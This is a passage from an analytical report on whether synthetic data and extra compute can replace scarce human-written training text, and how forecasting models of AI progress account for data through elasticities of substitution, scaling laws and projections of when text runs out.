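This is a nested production function. One production step turns compute into text, and its output is an input to another step, which turns parameters and text into a trained model. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N, so if the generator is as large as the model in training, the two steps together need

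C = 6NU + 8NG

Suppose each generated token is worth a constant fraction q of a human token. A developer who loses one human token then has to generate 1/q tokens to replace it. Generating and training on these takes 8N/q operations, but the developer saves the 6N needed to train on the lost token. The net increase is N(8/q − 6) operations, which is 2N if q = 1 and 74N if q = 0.1. For a given model size, the extra compute per lost token stays the same however little human text is left. The isoquant between compute and human text is therefore a straight line that reaches zero human text, and σ between them is infinite. The σ between parameters and effective data is still about 0.74, but extra compute can now increase both.

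Now suppose that effective data can never exceed m times the human text. Generation then has a ceiling, as repetition does in the law of Muennighoff and colleagues. Once the developer reaches the ceiling, extra compute can only enlarge the model, and σ falls back to 0.74 or less. A higher m still helps, because it lowers the minimum amount of human text needed. If both exponents are 0.35, generation with m = 5 lowers that minimum from 13.8% of the compute-optimal amount to 2.8%.

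So a forecaster can't choose σ for compute and human text without first deciding how q changes as G grows. The benefit could also fall between these two cases, for example by growing with the square root of G. It would then have no ceiling, but progress would be slower in the long run than with a constant q.

### What generation costs

Replacing D human tokens takes D/q generated ones. Generating and training on them takes 8ND/q operations instead of 6ND, so compute rises by a factor of

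4/(3q)

This factor is 1.3 if q = 1, 2.7 if q = 0.5 and 13 if q = 0.1. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by these factors in about 2, 7 and 19 months. After that, further increases in compute lower the loss as much as they would have with unlimited human text.

A developer who has some human text left needs less compute than this. The table shows the compute needed to match a compute-optimal model when both exponents are 0.35, each token is read once, and the model size and amount of generated text are chosen to minimize compute.

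| Human text, as a share of the start | No generation | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25× | 1.15× | 1.25× | 1.25× |
| 25% | 4.1× | 1.25× | 2.2× | 4.1× |
| 15% | 530× | 1.3× | 2.4× | 11× |
| 0% | impossible | 1.3× | 2.7× | 13× |

Where an entry equals the one under "No generation", using a larger model takes less compute than generating text. Even a low q makes a big difference once very little human text is left.

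Repeating existing text is a stronger alternative to generating new text than training a larger model is. Generating a token and training on it takes a third more compute than training on a repeated one (8N instead of 6N), so the generated token has to improve the model at least a third more to be worthwhile. Since a second pass over the same text helps nearly as much as fresh text, generating text is worthwhile only once repetition has become much less useful.

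The formula also leaves out some of the compute. A generator that rephrases a document has to read it first. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts this as another 2N operations per token, which raises the factor to 5/(3q). If only one generated token in ten passes a quality filter, the factor is 4.3/q, not counting the compute for reading the documents or running the filter.

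Filtering synthetic data can cost far more than generating it. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports that generating synthetic examples of helpful answers for post-training, the stage after pretraining, cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67. Judging cost more because the judge model wrote 1.3 billion tokens and the generator wrote only 24 million.

Generating text takes much less compute with a small generator. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, found that text from a generator with 70 billion parameters was no better for pretraining than text from one with 8 billion. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports negligible gains beyond 1 billion parameters for most rephrasing prompts. If a model with 70 billion parameters trains on rephrasings by a model with 1.7 billion, generation adds less than 2%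 to the compute per generated token, so the factor is close to 1/q and the main uncertainty is the value of q.

### Measuring the worth of a generated token

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web text, machine-made text and mixtures of the two. Models trained only on rephrased web pages did about as well as those trained on the originals, which suggests a q of about 1. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds original text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster.

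But these experiments don't measure how well compute replaces human text, because the supply of web pages to rephrase grew along with the generated text. The web text was also unfiltered, so part of the gain probably came from cleaning it up. To measure q for a developer who is short of text, an experiment has to keep the human text fixed and generate increasing amounts of new text from it.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline already repeated the text, with a carefully chosen number of epochs and weight decay, and reached a loss of 3.55. They then used a model with 8 billion parameters to rephrase each document up to 32 times. This lowered the loss on ordinary web text to 3.41, the same improvement as having 1.48 times as much human text.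 By 32 rephrasings, the loss had almost stopped falling.

Based on the average length of a rephrasing, the 32 versions total about 3.7 billion tokens. They were equivalent to 96 million additional human tokens, so q averaged about 0.026, and it was even lower for the last versions. Results were better when the generator wrote explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next and the researchers inserted these into the original. This was equivalent to having 1.80 times the human text and used only about 2.2 billion generated tokens, for an average q of about 0.07.

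*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports much larger gains. Its system, SynPro, rephrases documents and turns them into questions, explanations and other formats. It also retrains the generator during pretraining, rewarding text that is well written, faithful to its source and useful to the model at that stage. The paper measures results by how much fresh human text would give the same average score on nine tests in one epoch.

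| Model size | Human text | Repetition equals | SynPro equals | Tokens processed with SynPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 48.0 billion |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 56.8 billion |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 69.9 billion |

In the last two rows, the average token the model processed was worth slightly more than a fresh human-written one. This probably reflects the choice of tests. Much of the generated text consists of questions and answers, and the 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 45.9% on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, compared with 40.6% for the model trained on fresh text. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 49.2%, compared with 52.6% for the fresh-text model, and so closed only about half of the gap between repetition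 and fresh text. The gain in loss on human text is therefore likely to be smaller than the table suggests.

### How the ceiling depends on model size

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted q directly. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion human tokens, adding either repeats or up to 16 paraphrases of each document. In their law, which has the same form as the nested function above,

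q = (R\*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R\*)), with r = G/U

The first generated tokens count as much as human ones, and the total benefit levels off at R\* times the human text. R\* is a fitted function of model size and tokens per parameter. At 20 human tokens per parameter, the published constants give paraphrases an R\* of about 35 for a 30-million-parameter model, but only 0.7 for a 600-million-parameter model. For the larger model, q averages about 0.54 when there is as much generated text as human text, and 0.045 when there is 16 times as much. Repetition has an R\* of about 4 for that model, so it works better than paraphrasing.

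Qin and colleagues project that paraphrasing stops helping models with 7 billion or more parameters if human text is plentiful, but Kim and colleagues found that a model five times larger gained more from the same generated text. These results are compatible because human text grows with the model in the first case and stays fixed in the second. With human text fixed, Qin and colleagues' constants imply that a model five times larger has a ceiling about 40% higher. The fixed-text comparison is the relevant one when compute grows much faster than text.

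But the same constants give an impossible result when human text is scarce. For a 600-million-parameter model, they imply that effective data can reach at most about 30 billion tokens if the developer has 1.2 billion tokens of human text, but only 21 billion if the developer has 12 billion. More human text can't lower the maximum, because the developer could ignore the extra text. The law is therefore unreliable for developers with few human tokens per parameter, who have the most reason to generate text.

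Roberts and colleagues dispute the projection for large models. They used 10²² operations to train a 22-billion-parameter model on a mix containing 32% rewritten text. It reached 0.983 bits per byte on a collection of 16 text sources (lower is better), compared with 1.061 for a model trained on human text alone. But a third of the average gain came from a single source, computer code, and the model that did the rewriting had trained on far more code than the human text in the experiment contained. On a large collection of ordinary English web pages, the two models were almost equal, at 0.828 and 0.827. The gain shows that generated text can pass on what another model learned from other data, but that doesn't help a developer who has already used all the available text.

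### The best mixture

Published recommendations for the share of generated text in training data range from under 10% to 90%, mostly because the studies differ in how scarce human text was and how they measured success.

| Study and setting | Best share of generated text |
|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, loss, plentiful web text | about 30% |
| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, average test score | 60–80% |
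| Roberts and colleagues, loss, plentiful human text | under 10%, rising to 32% with more compute |
| Roberts and colleagues, loss, 5 billion human tokens, 3-billion-parameter model | 13%, rising to 71% with more compute |
| Kim and colleagues, loss, 200 million human tokens | about 75–90% |

The fourth row comes closest to the forecaster's question. Roberts and colleagues gave each model a fixed 5 billion human tokens and enough compute for the equivalent of 3 to 24 epochs, and counted the compute used to generate rewrites against that budget. For the largest model, the best plan shifted from mostly repeating the human text at 3 epochs to mostly training on rewrites at 24. The best mixture beat the best result from human text alone at all four model sizes. The loss was still falling slightly at the largest budget, so the experiment doesn't locate a ceiling, although it does show diminishing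 returns.

The type of text also matters. Kang and colleagues tested textbook chapters generated from keywords instead of from complete documents. Models trained only on these chapters did clearly worse than models trained on web text, and for small models and datasets, the chapters' best share of the training data was under 5%.

Other studies did find a plateau. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), Zeyu Qin, Qingxiu Dong and colleagues generated mathematical text from web documents and found that gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) describes generating up to 700 million tokens from the documents of a reading-comprehension test. Accuracy levelled off with every existing method, even when a 70-billion-parameter model replaced the 8-billion-parameter generator.

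### Answers that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Compute produces the attempts, but they are useful for training only if something can tell good from bad. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, and a set of tests can for software. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that checking an answer is easier than finding it, so a model can generate many attempts and learn from the few that succeed. Training data made this way could be better than human examples.

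He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured a counterpart of q for models that learn to use software tools. They mixed equal amounts of real and synthetic data, using several methods for each type. A synthetic environment, such as a simulated app, was worth 0.59 to 0.71 of a real one, a synthetic task 0.51 to 0.57, and a synthetic record of a model working through a task 0.31 to 0.42.

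They attribute this order to how strictly something outside the model checks the data. A computer runs the code of a synthetic environment at every step, but a record of the model's own behaviour may repeat its mistakes. With total data held constant, performance fell 5% below the level reached with real data alone once synthetic environments outnumbered real ones by 9.4 to 1. The ratio was 3.4 to 1 for tasks and 1.4 to 1 for records of behaviour. Checking therefore delays the decline in the synthetic data's value but doesn't prevent it, at least for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

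### Can generated text contain anything new?

The strongest objection to generated data is that it adds no information about the world. A generator trained on a collection of text has only the information in that text. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. On this view, any gain must come from outside the original text, for example from a generator trained on other text.

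The theorem limits how much information the text contains, but not how much of it a model learns. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet a player who knows only the rules plays badly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself, without any human games. Its computation put what the rules already implied into a form the program could use, without adding any facts about chess. Rephrasing a document may do the same on a smaller scale, by making explicit a connection that the model missed in the original.

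Two experiments test whether a model can gain from generated text when the generator has no more information than the model. Roberts and colleagues used a generator of the same size as the model in training, pretrained on the same 5 billion tokens. Yu and Xiong built a generator from their own 400-million-parameter model. This preserved most of SynPro's gain, which was equivalent to 32.0 billion fresh tokens instead of 34.1 billion. However, the first generator was also trained on 7 million tokens of rewrites by a stronger model, and outside models scored the second generator's text during its training. This outside input was small compared with the gains, so most of the benefit probably came from the human text.

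This reply supports a ceiling for some kinds of knowledge and not for others. Mathematics has no obvious ceiling, because a few axioms have endless consequences and a computer can check each proof. A collection of news reports implies far less about events that nobody reported. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a catch-22 that sceptics see in practical work, where models can't generate realistic data about messy real situations until they understand them better, and won't understand them better until they have such data. For knowledge of that kind, q could be close to zero from the start, however much compute a developer has.

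## What do existing forecasting models assume about data?

Most models that forecast AI progress have no separate input for data. In effect, they assume that data grows with compute at no cost or that compute can easily replace it. Projections of when text will run out start with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which is closer to assuming that compute can't replace data at all. None of these models uses a measured elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and unique tokens, and AI companies publish too little about their data for anyone to estimate σ from their behaviour.

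### Models that run on effective compute

Many forecasts use a single input called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result, each operation counts as two.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, an early formal model published by Open Philanthropy, leaves out data, which Davidson lists among its limitations. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. It calculates effective compute in the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending. Davidson's best guess was that automating all the tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.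 The model's median estimate for the transition was three years, partly because AI does more and more of the research on software and chips.

If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so 10,000 times the compute requires 100 times the text. Over three years, the amount of text would have to grow 4.6-fold a year. Methods that use text more efficiently would reduce the amount needed, but the amount of text multiplied by the efficiency of its use would still have to rise 100-fold.

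A forecaster can safely leave data out in two cases. The first is when effective data keeps pace with compute, because compute then predicts output whatever σ is. The second is when text stays scarce but σ is well above 1, so the shortage hardly matters. A σ of exactly 1 isn't enough, because output then grows more slowly than it did when text was growing too.

When neither case holds, the error grows with compute, as the single-pass Chinchilla law shows. Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and a developer at the compute-optimal split gets no new text. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 28%, compared with 33% if text could grow too. With 10,000 times the compute, the reductions are 48% and 80%. Leaving out data therefore makes little difference to a forecast for the next year or so, but a large difference over the gap in Davidson's model.

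Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects effective compute to a model of the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, the resulting effective compute automates tasks, and part of the extra output is reinvested. The model includes several bottlenecks, such as the rising cost of expanding chip production quickly and the heat that computation gives off. It has a parameter for how easily one labour task can replace another, but none for how easily compute and data can replace each other.

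Epoch AI acknowledges that this omission could make GATE's timelines too optimistic. It suggests adding data as "a complementary input alongside compute", which would mean a σ below 1. It also lists data requirements and availability as a topic for future work. For now, a user who expects a data shortage can only approximate its effects, for example by lowering the ceiling on software efficiency or raising the compute required for full automation, and neither setting depends on how much text is left.

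Better data can still enter these models as software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better filtering of training data this way because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Extrapolating past software progress therefore assumes that data quality will keep improving, and does not account for the text that filtering removes.

Leaving out a data term matters more when effective compute grows faster. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later revision of Davidson's model, puts this growth at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. By the square-root rule, effective data would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold.

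### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also describes a model built around effective compute. The model first predicts when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. To estimate how much effective compute this requires, it extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It then simulates the growth of effective compute, including the boost from AI systems that help with research.

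The model implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. This is an assumption about the supply of data and does not specify σ. It is a strong assumption because algorithmic progress in the model speeds up as AI takes over research. If algorithms start improving three times as fast, so does data, without any extra resources.

That assumption could be roughly right for mathematics and code, where a computer can check machine-made data. It is less plausible for data from medical trials or factories, which can't arrive three times as fast just because AI research has sped up.

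Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, adjusted for this problem by judgement, moving the model's median date from late 2030 to mid-2032. The main reasons were possible unknown errors and data bottlenecks, but Lifland didn't say how much each contributed. Lifland guessed that modelling data would move the forecast "a bit" later, at least if developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data.

The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later added two ways to estimate what is needed to automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on revenue. Both still express the requirement in effective compute.

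In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The forecast was a response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress, it must have sped up too. A forecast of rapid acceleration therefore depends more on the assumption of proportionality than a forecast of steady growth does.

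### Projecting when text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues model data explicitly. They estimate that the effective stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and the value of repeating text. They then project the size of the largest training set by combining an extrapolation of historical growth in training sets with an estimate of how many tokens a compute-optimal run would use, given projected compute.

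The second method relies on a fixed ratio. If a developer trains on r tokens per parameter, a run on D tokens uses D/r parameters, so its compute is

C = 6D²/r

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. Villalobos and colleagues give a limit of 5 × 10²⁸, which they expected developers to reach in 2028. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would grow from the first figure to the second in less than five months.

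Developers who overtrain use a higher r, which is in the denominator, so they run out of text at a lower level of compute. With five times the usual ratio, the limit is a fifth as high and developers reach it about a year earlier. With 100 times the ratio, they reach it almost three years earlier. These shifts agree with the published dates of 2027 and 2025, respectively. The factor of 100 is the most overtraining that might be profitable, according to a simple model of developers' revenues and costs.

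Developers don't seem to have taken the most extreme path. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, were trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens, far below 300 trillion. Other developers may have used more, but many leading companies don't disclose the size of their training sets.

The projected date also depends on training methods. In 2022, the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. The 2024 revision moved the date to about 2028, for two reasons. Carefully filtered web text had proved better for training than curated sources such as books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Experiments with training on repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five. Neither change came from finding new text, so the estimated stock partly reflects how well developers can use text.

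Using a fixed ratio to project demand is like assuming a σ of 0, as Hao and Merrill's economic model does explicitly. But Villalobos and colleagues expect progress to continue for a while after the text runs out. They estimate that training larger models on the same text could bring the same gains as up to 100 times more compute would with plentiful text, after which progress would level off. A direct calculation with the original Chinchilla constants gives about 50 times. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 50-fold increase takes between two and three years, but getting all of the gain would require an infinitely large model.

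The projected date is therefore when developers have to start replacing text with something else. Villalobos and colleagues expect them to succeed, because scarcity will lead companies to spend more on synthetic data, other types of data and data-efficient methods. The projection itself doesn't include this response to scarcity.

### Allowing for repetition and larger models

Some informal forecasts calculate the largest useful training run directly from the number of unique tokens, U, and the number of epochs, e. Repetition raises the number of tokens processed to eU, so the formula becomes

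C = 6(eU)²/r

One such calculation from 2025 uses a value of r much higher than 20. It assumes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (the active ones) for each token. Measurements published in January 2025 suggested that such models need three times as many tokens per active parameter as dense models when an eighth of their parameters are active, and six times as many when about 1/32 are. Meta had reported an optimum of about 40 tokens per parameter for its dense Llama 3 model, so these multiples give 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

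The table applies the formula to 100 trillion unique tokens, with each repeat counted in full.

| Epochs | Largest run at 20 tokens per active parameter | At 120 | At 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 15 | 6.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 5.6 × 10²⁸ |

The 2025 calculation was for a training system that might cost $140 billion in 2028 and supply about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. At 240 tokens per active parameter, a run of that size would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes through 100 trillion, and would probably not work well with that much repetition. Under the law of Muennighoff and colleagues, 15 epochs are worth only about 10 epochs of fresh text, which roughly halves the largest run in the table's last row.

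Small changes in these assumptions move the forecast by years. Going from one epoch to five raises the limit 25-fold, or two years of compute growth at fivefold per year. Going from 20 to 240 tokens per active parameter lowers it 12-fold, or about a year and a half of growth. Forecasters who agree on the amount of text could therefore still disagree widely about when it will limit training.

If repeated text counts as much as new text up to a maximum number of epochs, developers can replace unique text with repeats without using more compute until they reach that maximum. The isoquant between compute and unique tokens still has the sharp corner of the fixed-proportions case, but at a smaller amount of unique text.

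A 2026 revision of the calculation lets the size of the model change as well. Its example is a run of 5 × 10²⁹ operations, enough to train a model with 19 trillion active parameters on 4,500 trillion tokens, at 240 tokens per active parameter. The developer is assumed to have only 180 trillion unique tokens, a twenty-fifth of what the run needs, and perhaps half of those are non-text data such as images and video. Under the earlier method the developer would repeat the data 25 times, whereas under the revision the developer trains a model five times larger and repeats the data only five times. The compute is the same because five times as many parameters process a fifth as many tokens.

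Splitting the shortage equally between model size and epochs is a rough rule based on runs of about 10¹⁹ operations. It comes fairly close to the best plans in Lovelace and colleagues' tests. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the rule gives 1.6 billion parameters and four epochs, while the best plan used 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. With half the compute, the rule gives 1 billion parameters and 3.4 epochs, while the best plan used 700 million parameters and five epochs.

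The revised calculation doesn't estimate the loss from such a run, so it doesn't determine σ. The same tests suggest how much the shortage might delay progress. When Lovelace and colleagues used 16 to 23 times less text than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for, their runs did about as well as runs with fresh text and a third of the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, losing two thirds of it means a delay of about eight months. This estimate is valid only if the same result holds for a run tens of billions of times larger, and the delay would increase as the gap between compute and text widened.

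### Giving data its own elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 model of AI systems improving AI research has output elasticities for data, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Each is the percentage by which capabilities rise when that input increases by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a separate quantity that determines how these output elasticities change.

In a CES function with equal weights and equal amounts of compute and data, a 1% increase in compute raises output by 0.5%, whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ). After compute has grown tenfold with no new data, another 1% increase still raises output by 0.5% if σ is 1, but by only 0.09% if σ is 0.5. Current output elasticities therefore can't show how soon data will become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that the elasticities stay constant, and note that a shortage of data could weaken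 the feedback from better AI to faster research.

In the version of their model with economic feedback, they also assume that the rate at which new data accumulates rises in proportion to output, which contributes to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They suggest that post-training data may be easier to expand than pretraining text, since AI systems could help design new training tasks, whereas better filtering of existing text is probably a one-time gain.

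However, when they calibrate the model, they leave out data and make capabilities depend only on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. They use the historical trend, in which each doubling of compute came with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Training sets grew over the same years, so some of that gain may be due to more text. If training sets stop growing, another doubling of compute could add fewer points.

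Cunningham and colleagues report that there are "minimal existing estimates of data spend by labs". They suggest that AI companies should publish their data spending, or that researchers could reconstruct it from the records of data suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI. These figures would be useful because, for a cost-minimising firm with constant returns to scale, an input's share of costs equals its output elasticity. If such a firm spent a tenth of its training budget on data, its output elasticity for data would be 0.1.

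A single year's spending still wouldn't be enough to estimate σ. Researchers would need to see how data's share of spending changes when data becomes more expensive relative to compute, because the share rises only if σ is below 1. Spending can also understate how heavily a company depends on data, since the company could collect most of its text from the web at little cost.

### What company data can and can't show

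Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) argue in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that economists should treat data as a separate input, but leave open whether the production function is Cobb-Douglas, CES or something else. They see signs that data and compute are complements, since the best models need large amounts of both, but also signs of substitution through synthetic data. They describe the elasticities as "empirically undetermined". An ideal study would combine each company's training data with its models' performance and its revenue, but no public dataset does this.

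Their collection of data deals shows how hard it would be even to put a single price on data. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year. Microsoft's deal with HarperCollins pays $5,000 per book. If a book has 100,000 words, or about 125,000 tokens, that is 4 cents a token. By GATE's figure, a dollar's worth of chips performs about 10¹⁸ operations in a year, so training a model with 1 trillion parameters on one token costs less than a thousandth of a cent. The licensed token costs several thousand times as much as the compute to train on it once, while a token from the open web may cost almost nothing.

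Estimates from company data might depend heavily on how compute is measured, as estimates for research compute and labour do. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 between the two with one measure of compute and −0.10 with another. The second measure controlled for the size of training runs, on the assumption that researchers need larger experiments as models grow.

This control caused most of the change, and the second estimate is especially fragile because of how they filled in missing data. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so training compute was both part of the quantity they were trying to explain and one of the explanatory variables. The assumption also held constant the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong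 if the true ratio varied. The first estimate also has a weakness, because adding the control should not have changed the result if the first estimate were correctly specified.

Researchers could easily make the same mistake with compute and text. Suppose a researcher doesn't know how much text a company used and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Text and parameters would then be exactly proportional in the data, and the estimated σ between them would be close to 0 whatever its true value. Controlled training runs avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the amounts of text and compute separately.

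Until better evidence exists, how each model treats data is mostly its builders' choice. The table expresses these choices as assumptions about supply and σ.

| Model | How data enters | Supply of data | σ between compute and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | It doesn't | Keeps pace at no cost, unless σ is high | Any value if data keeps pace, otherwise well above 1 |
| *GATE* | Only through software efficiency | Same as above | Same as above |
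| AI Futures Model | In proportion to algorithmic progress | Speeds up as AI automates research | Not specified |
| Villalobos and colleagues | Fixed ratio of tokens to parameters | Slowly growing stock of public text | 0 up to the exhaustion date, then below 1 |
| Fixed ratio with repetition | Unique tokens multiplied by epochs | Fixed | Free replacement up to a maximum number of epochs, then 0 |
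| Repetition with a larger model | Shortage split between model size and epochs | Fixed | Some substitution, but no value given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Its own output elasticity, but absent from the calibration | Grows with the economy in one version | Not specified, or 1 if output elasticities are constant |

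## How does the elasticity change projected growth?

In balanced growth, text grows in proportion to model size. If compute grows fivefold a year but text hardly grows, the gain after five years equals about one year of balanced growth if the elasticity σ is 0.5, 2.4 years if it is 0.74 and four years if it is 0.9.

These figures come from a CES function of parameters (N) and tokens (D), in which the model reads each token once. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between N and D is nearly constant, at about 0.74 in the Chinchilla law, so a forecaster can vary σ alone while keeping the starting inputs and output the same. This wouldn't work with compute and unique tokens as the inputs, because σ would then change along the isoquant. The calculation leaves out any effect of better AI on the supply of compute or text.

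### How σ enters the growth rate

The function is

F = [γN^ρ + (1 − γ)D^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A 1% increase in N raises output by s percent, and a 1% increase in D raises it by 1 − s percent, where

s = γN^ρ / [γN^ρ + (1 − γ)D^ρ]

Output growth is therefore a weighted average of the growth rates of the inputs:

g_F = s · g_N + (1 − s) · g_D

With text held fixed, all extra compute goes into parameters, so s is also the percentage gain from 1% more compute. The odds of compute's weight are

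s/(1 − s) = [γ/(1 − γ)] · (N/D)^ρ

N/D grows at the rate g_N − g_D, so the odds change at the rate ((σ − 1)/σ)(g_N − g_D). If σ is below 1 and parameters grow faster than text, compute counts for less each year.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. If text grows 3% a year, parameters can grow 5/1.03, or 4.85-fold. These formulas require continuous rates, which are 158% a year for parameters and 3% for text. With σ = 0.74, the odds then halve every 1.3 years. Compute's weight halves at almost the same pace once it is small.

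Economists once doubted that σ mattered much for growth. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, reports an approximation by Richard Nelson, which adds one term to the Cobb-Douglas growth rate:

½ · s(1 − s) · ((σ − 1)/σ) · (g_N − g_D)²

Nelson's inputs were capital and labour. US capital grew about 3% a year faster than the labour force between 1947 and 1960. With labour's share at two thirds, lowering the elasticity of substitution (σ) from 1 to 0.5 reduces annual growth by only 0.01 percentage points. The gap between the growth rates of parameters and text is about 50 times as wide, and the effect depends on the square of the gap. With equal weights on parameters and text, the same change in σ reduces the first year's growth rate by about 30 percentage points.

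Nerlove agreed that σ matters little over short periods when inputs grow at similar rates, but objected that it can matter a great deal over long periods or when one input grows much faster than the other. He also noted that ordinary measures of capital miss improvements in its quality and may understate the gap between the inputs' growth rates. Methods that make better use of parameters similarly widen the gap between N and D.

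### One example with six elasticities

In the table, the weights are equal and output starts at 1. Compute grows fivefold a year, and text grows 3% a year. The last column shows how many years of balanced growth would produce the same gain as the five years shown.

| σ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Equivalent years of balanced growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.2 |
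| 0.5 | 1.70 | 2.03 | 2.16 | 2.25 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| 0.74 | 2.01 | 3.34 | 4.73 | 5.96 | 6.96 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.16 | 4.38 | 8.31 | 14.8 | 24.9 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 5.00 | 11.2 | 25.0 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.35 | 6.10 | 17.4 | 53.9 | 181 | 6.5 |

The last column uses balanced-equivalent compute, the compute increase that would give the same gain if text could grow alongside the model. Doubling both N and D doubles output and takes four times the compute, so balanced-equivalent compute is the square of output. With σ = 0.74, output after five years is 6.96, the same as a 48-fold balanced increase in compute would give, but the developer has increased compute 3,125-fold.

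After one year, every row with σ from 0.74 to 1.2 is between 2.0 and 2.4. A forecaster looking one year ahead would gain little from knowing σ more precisely, as long as it isn't far below 0.74. By the fifth year, the same rows span a 26-fold range.

With σ = 0.74, compute's weight falls from 50% to 37% after one year, 25% after two and 6% after five. Output grows by 101% in the first year and by 17% in the fifth. In the long run, output grows only as fast as text, at 3% a year, as it does in every other row with σ below 1. At that rate, a year brings as much progress as two weeks of balanced growth.

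The row for σ = 1 is the same as balanced growth because output then depends only on N times D, which is proportional to compute. A shortage of text does not reduce output, since every token the developer doesn't process frees compute for a larger model. This holds only when the inputs are parameters and tokens with equal weights. If they were compute and text, a shortage of text would still slow growth at σ = 1. With σ = 1.2, lopsided growth produces more output than balanced growth. Hoffmann and colleagues ruled out both cases experimentally when they found that the best ratio of parameters to tokens lies between the extremes.

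At low values of σ, the growth rate of compute has little effect on output. With σ = 0.74, output after five years is 6.4 if compute grows fourfold a year and 7.3 if it grows sixfold. With σ = 1, the same growth rates give outputs of 32 and 88. Text growth has more influence when σ is 0.74. Output after five years is then 6.1 if text doesn't grow and 9.2 if it grows 10% a year, the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues consider.

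Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's published losses fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. With σ = 0.74, the decline would slow instead, with the reducible loss falling by 22% in the first year and by 5% in the fifth. Either text was not yet the limiting input, or better data and methods more than made up for the shortage of text.

### The ceiling when text is frozen

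If text doesn't grow at all and σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. Its value in balanced-equivalent compute follows in three steps:

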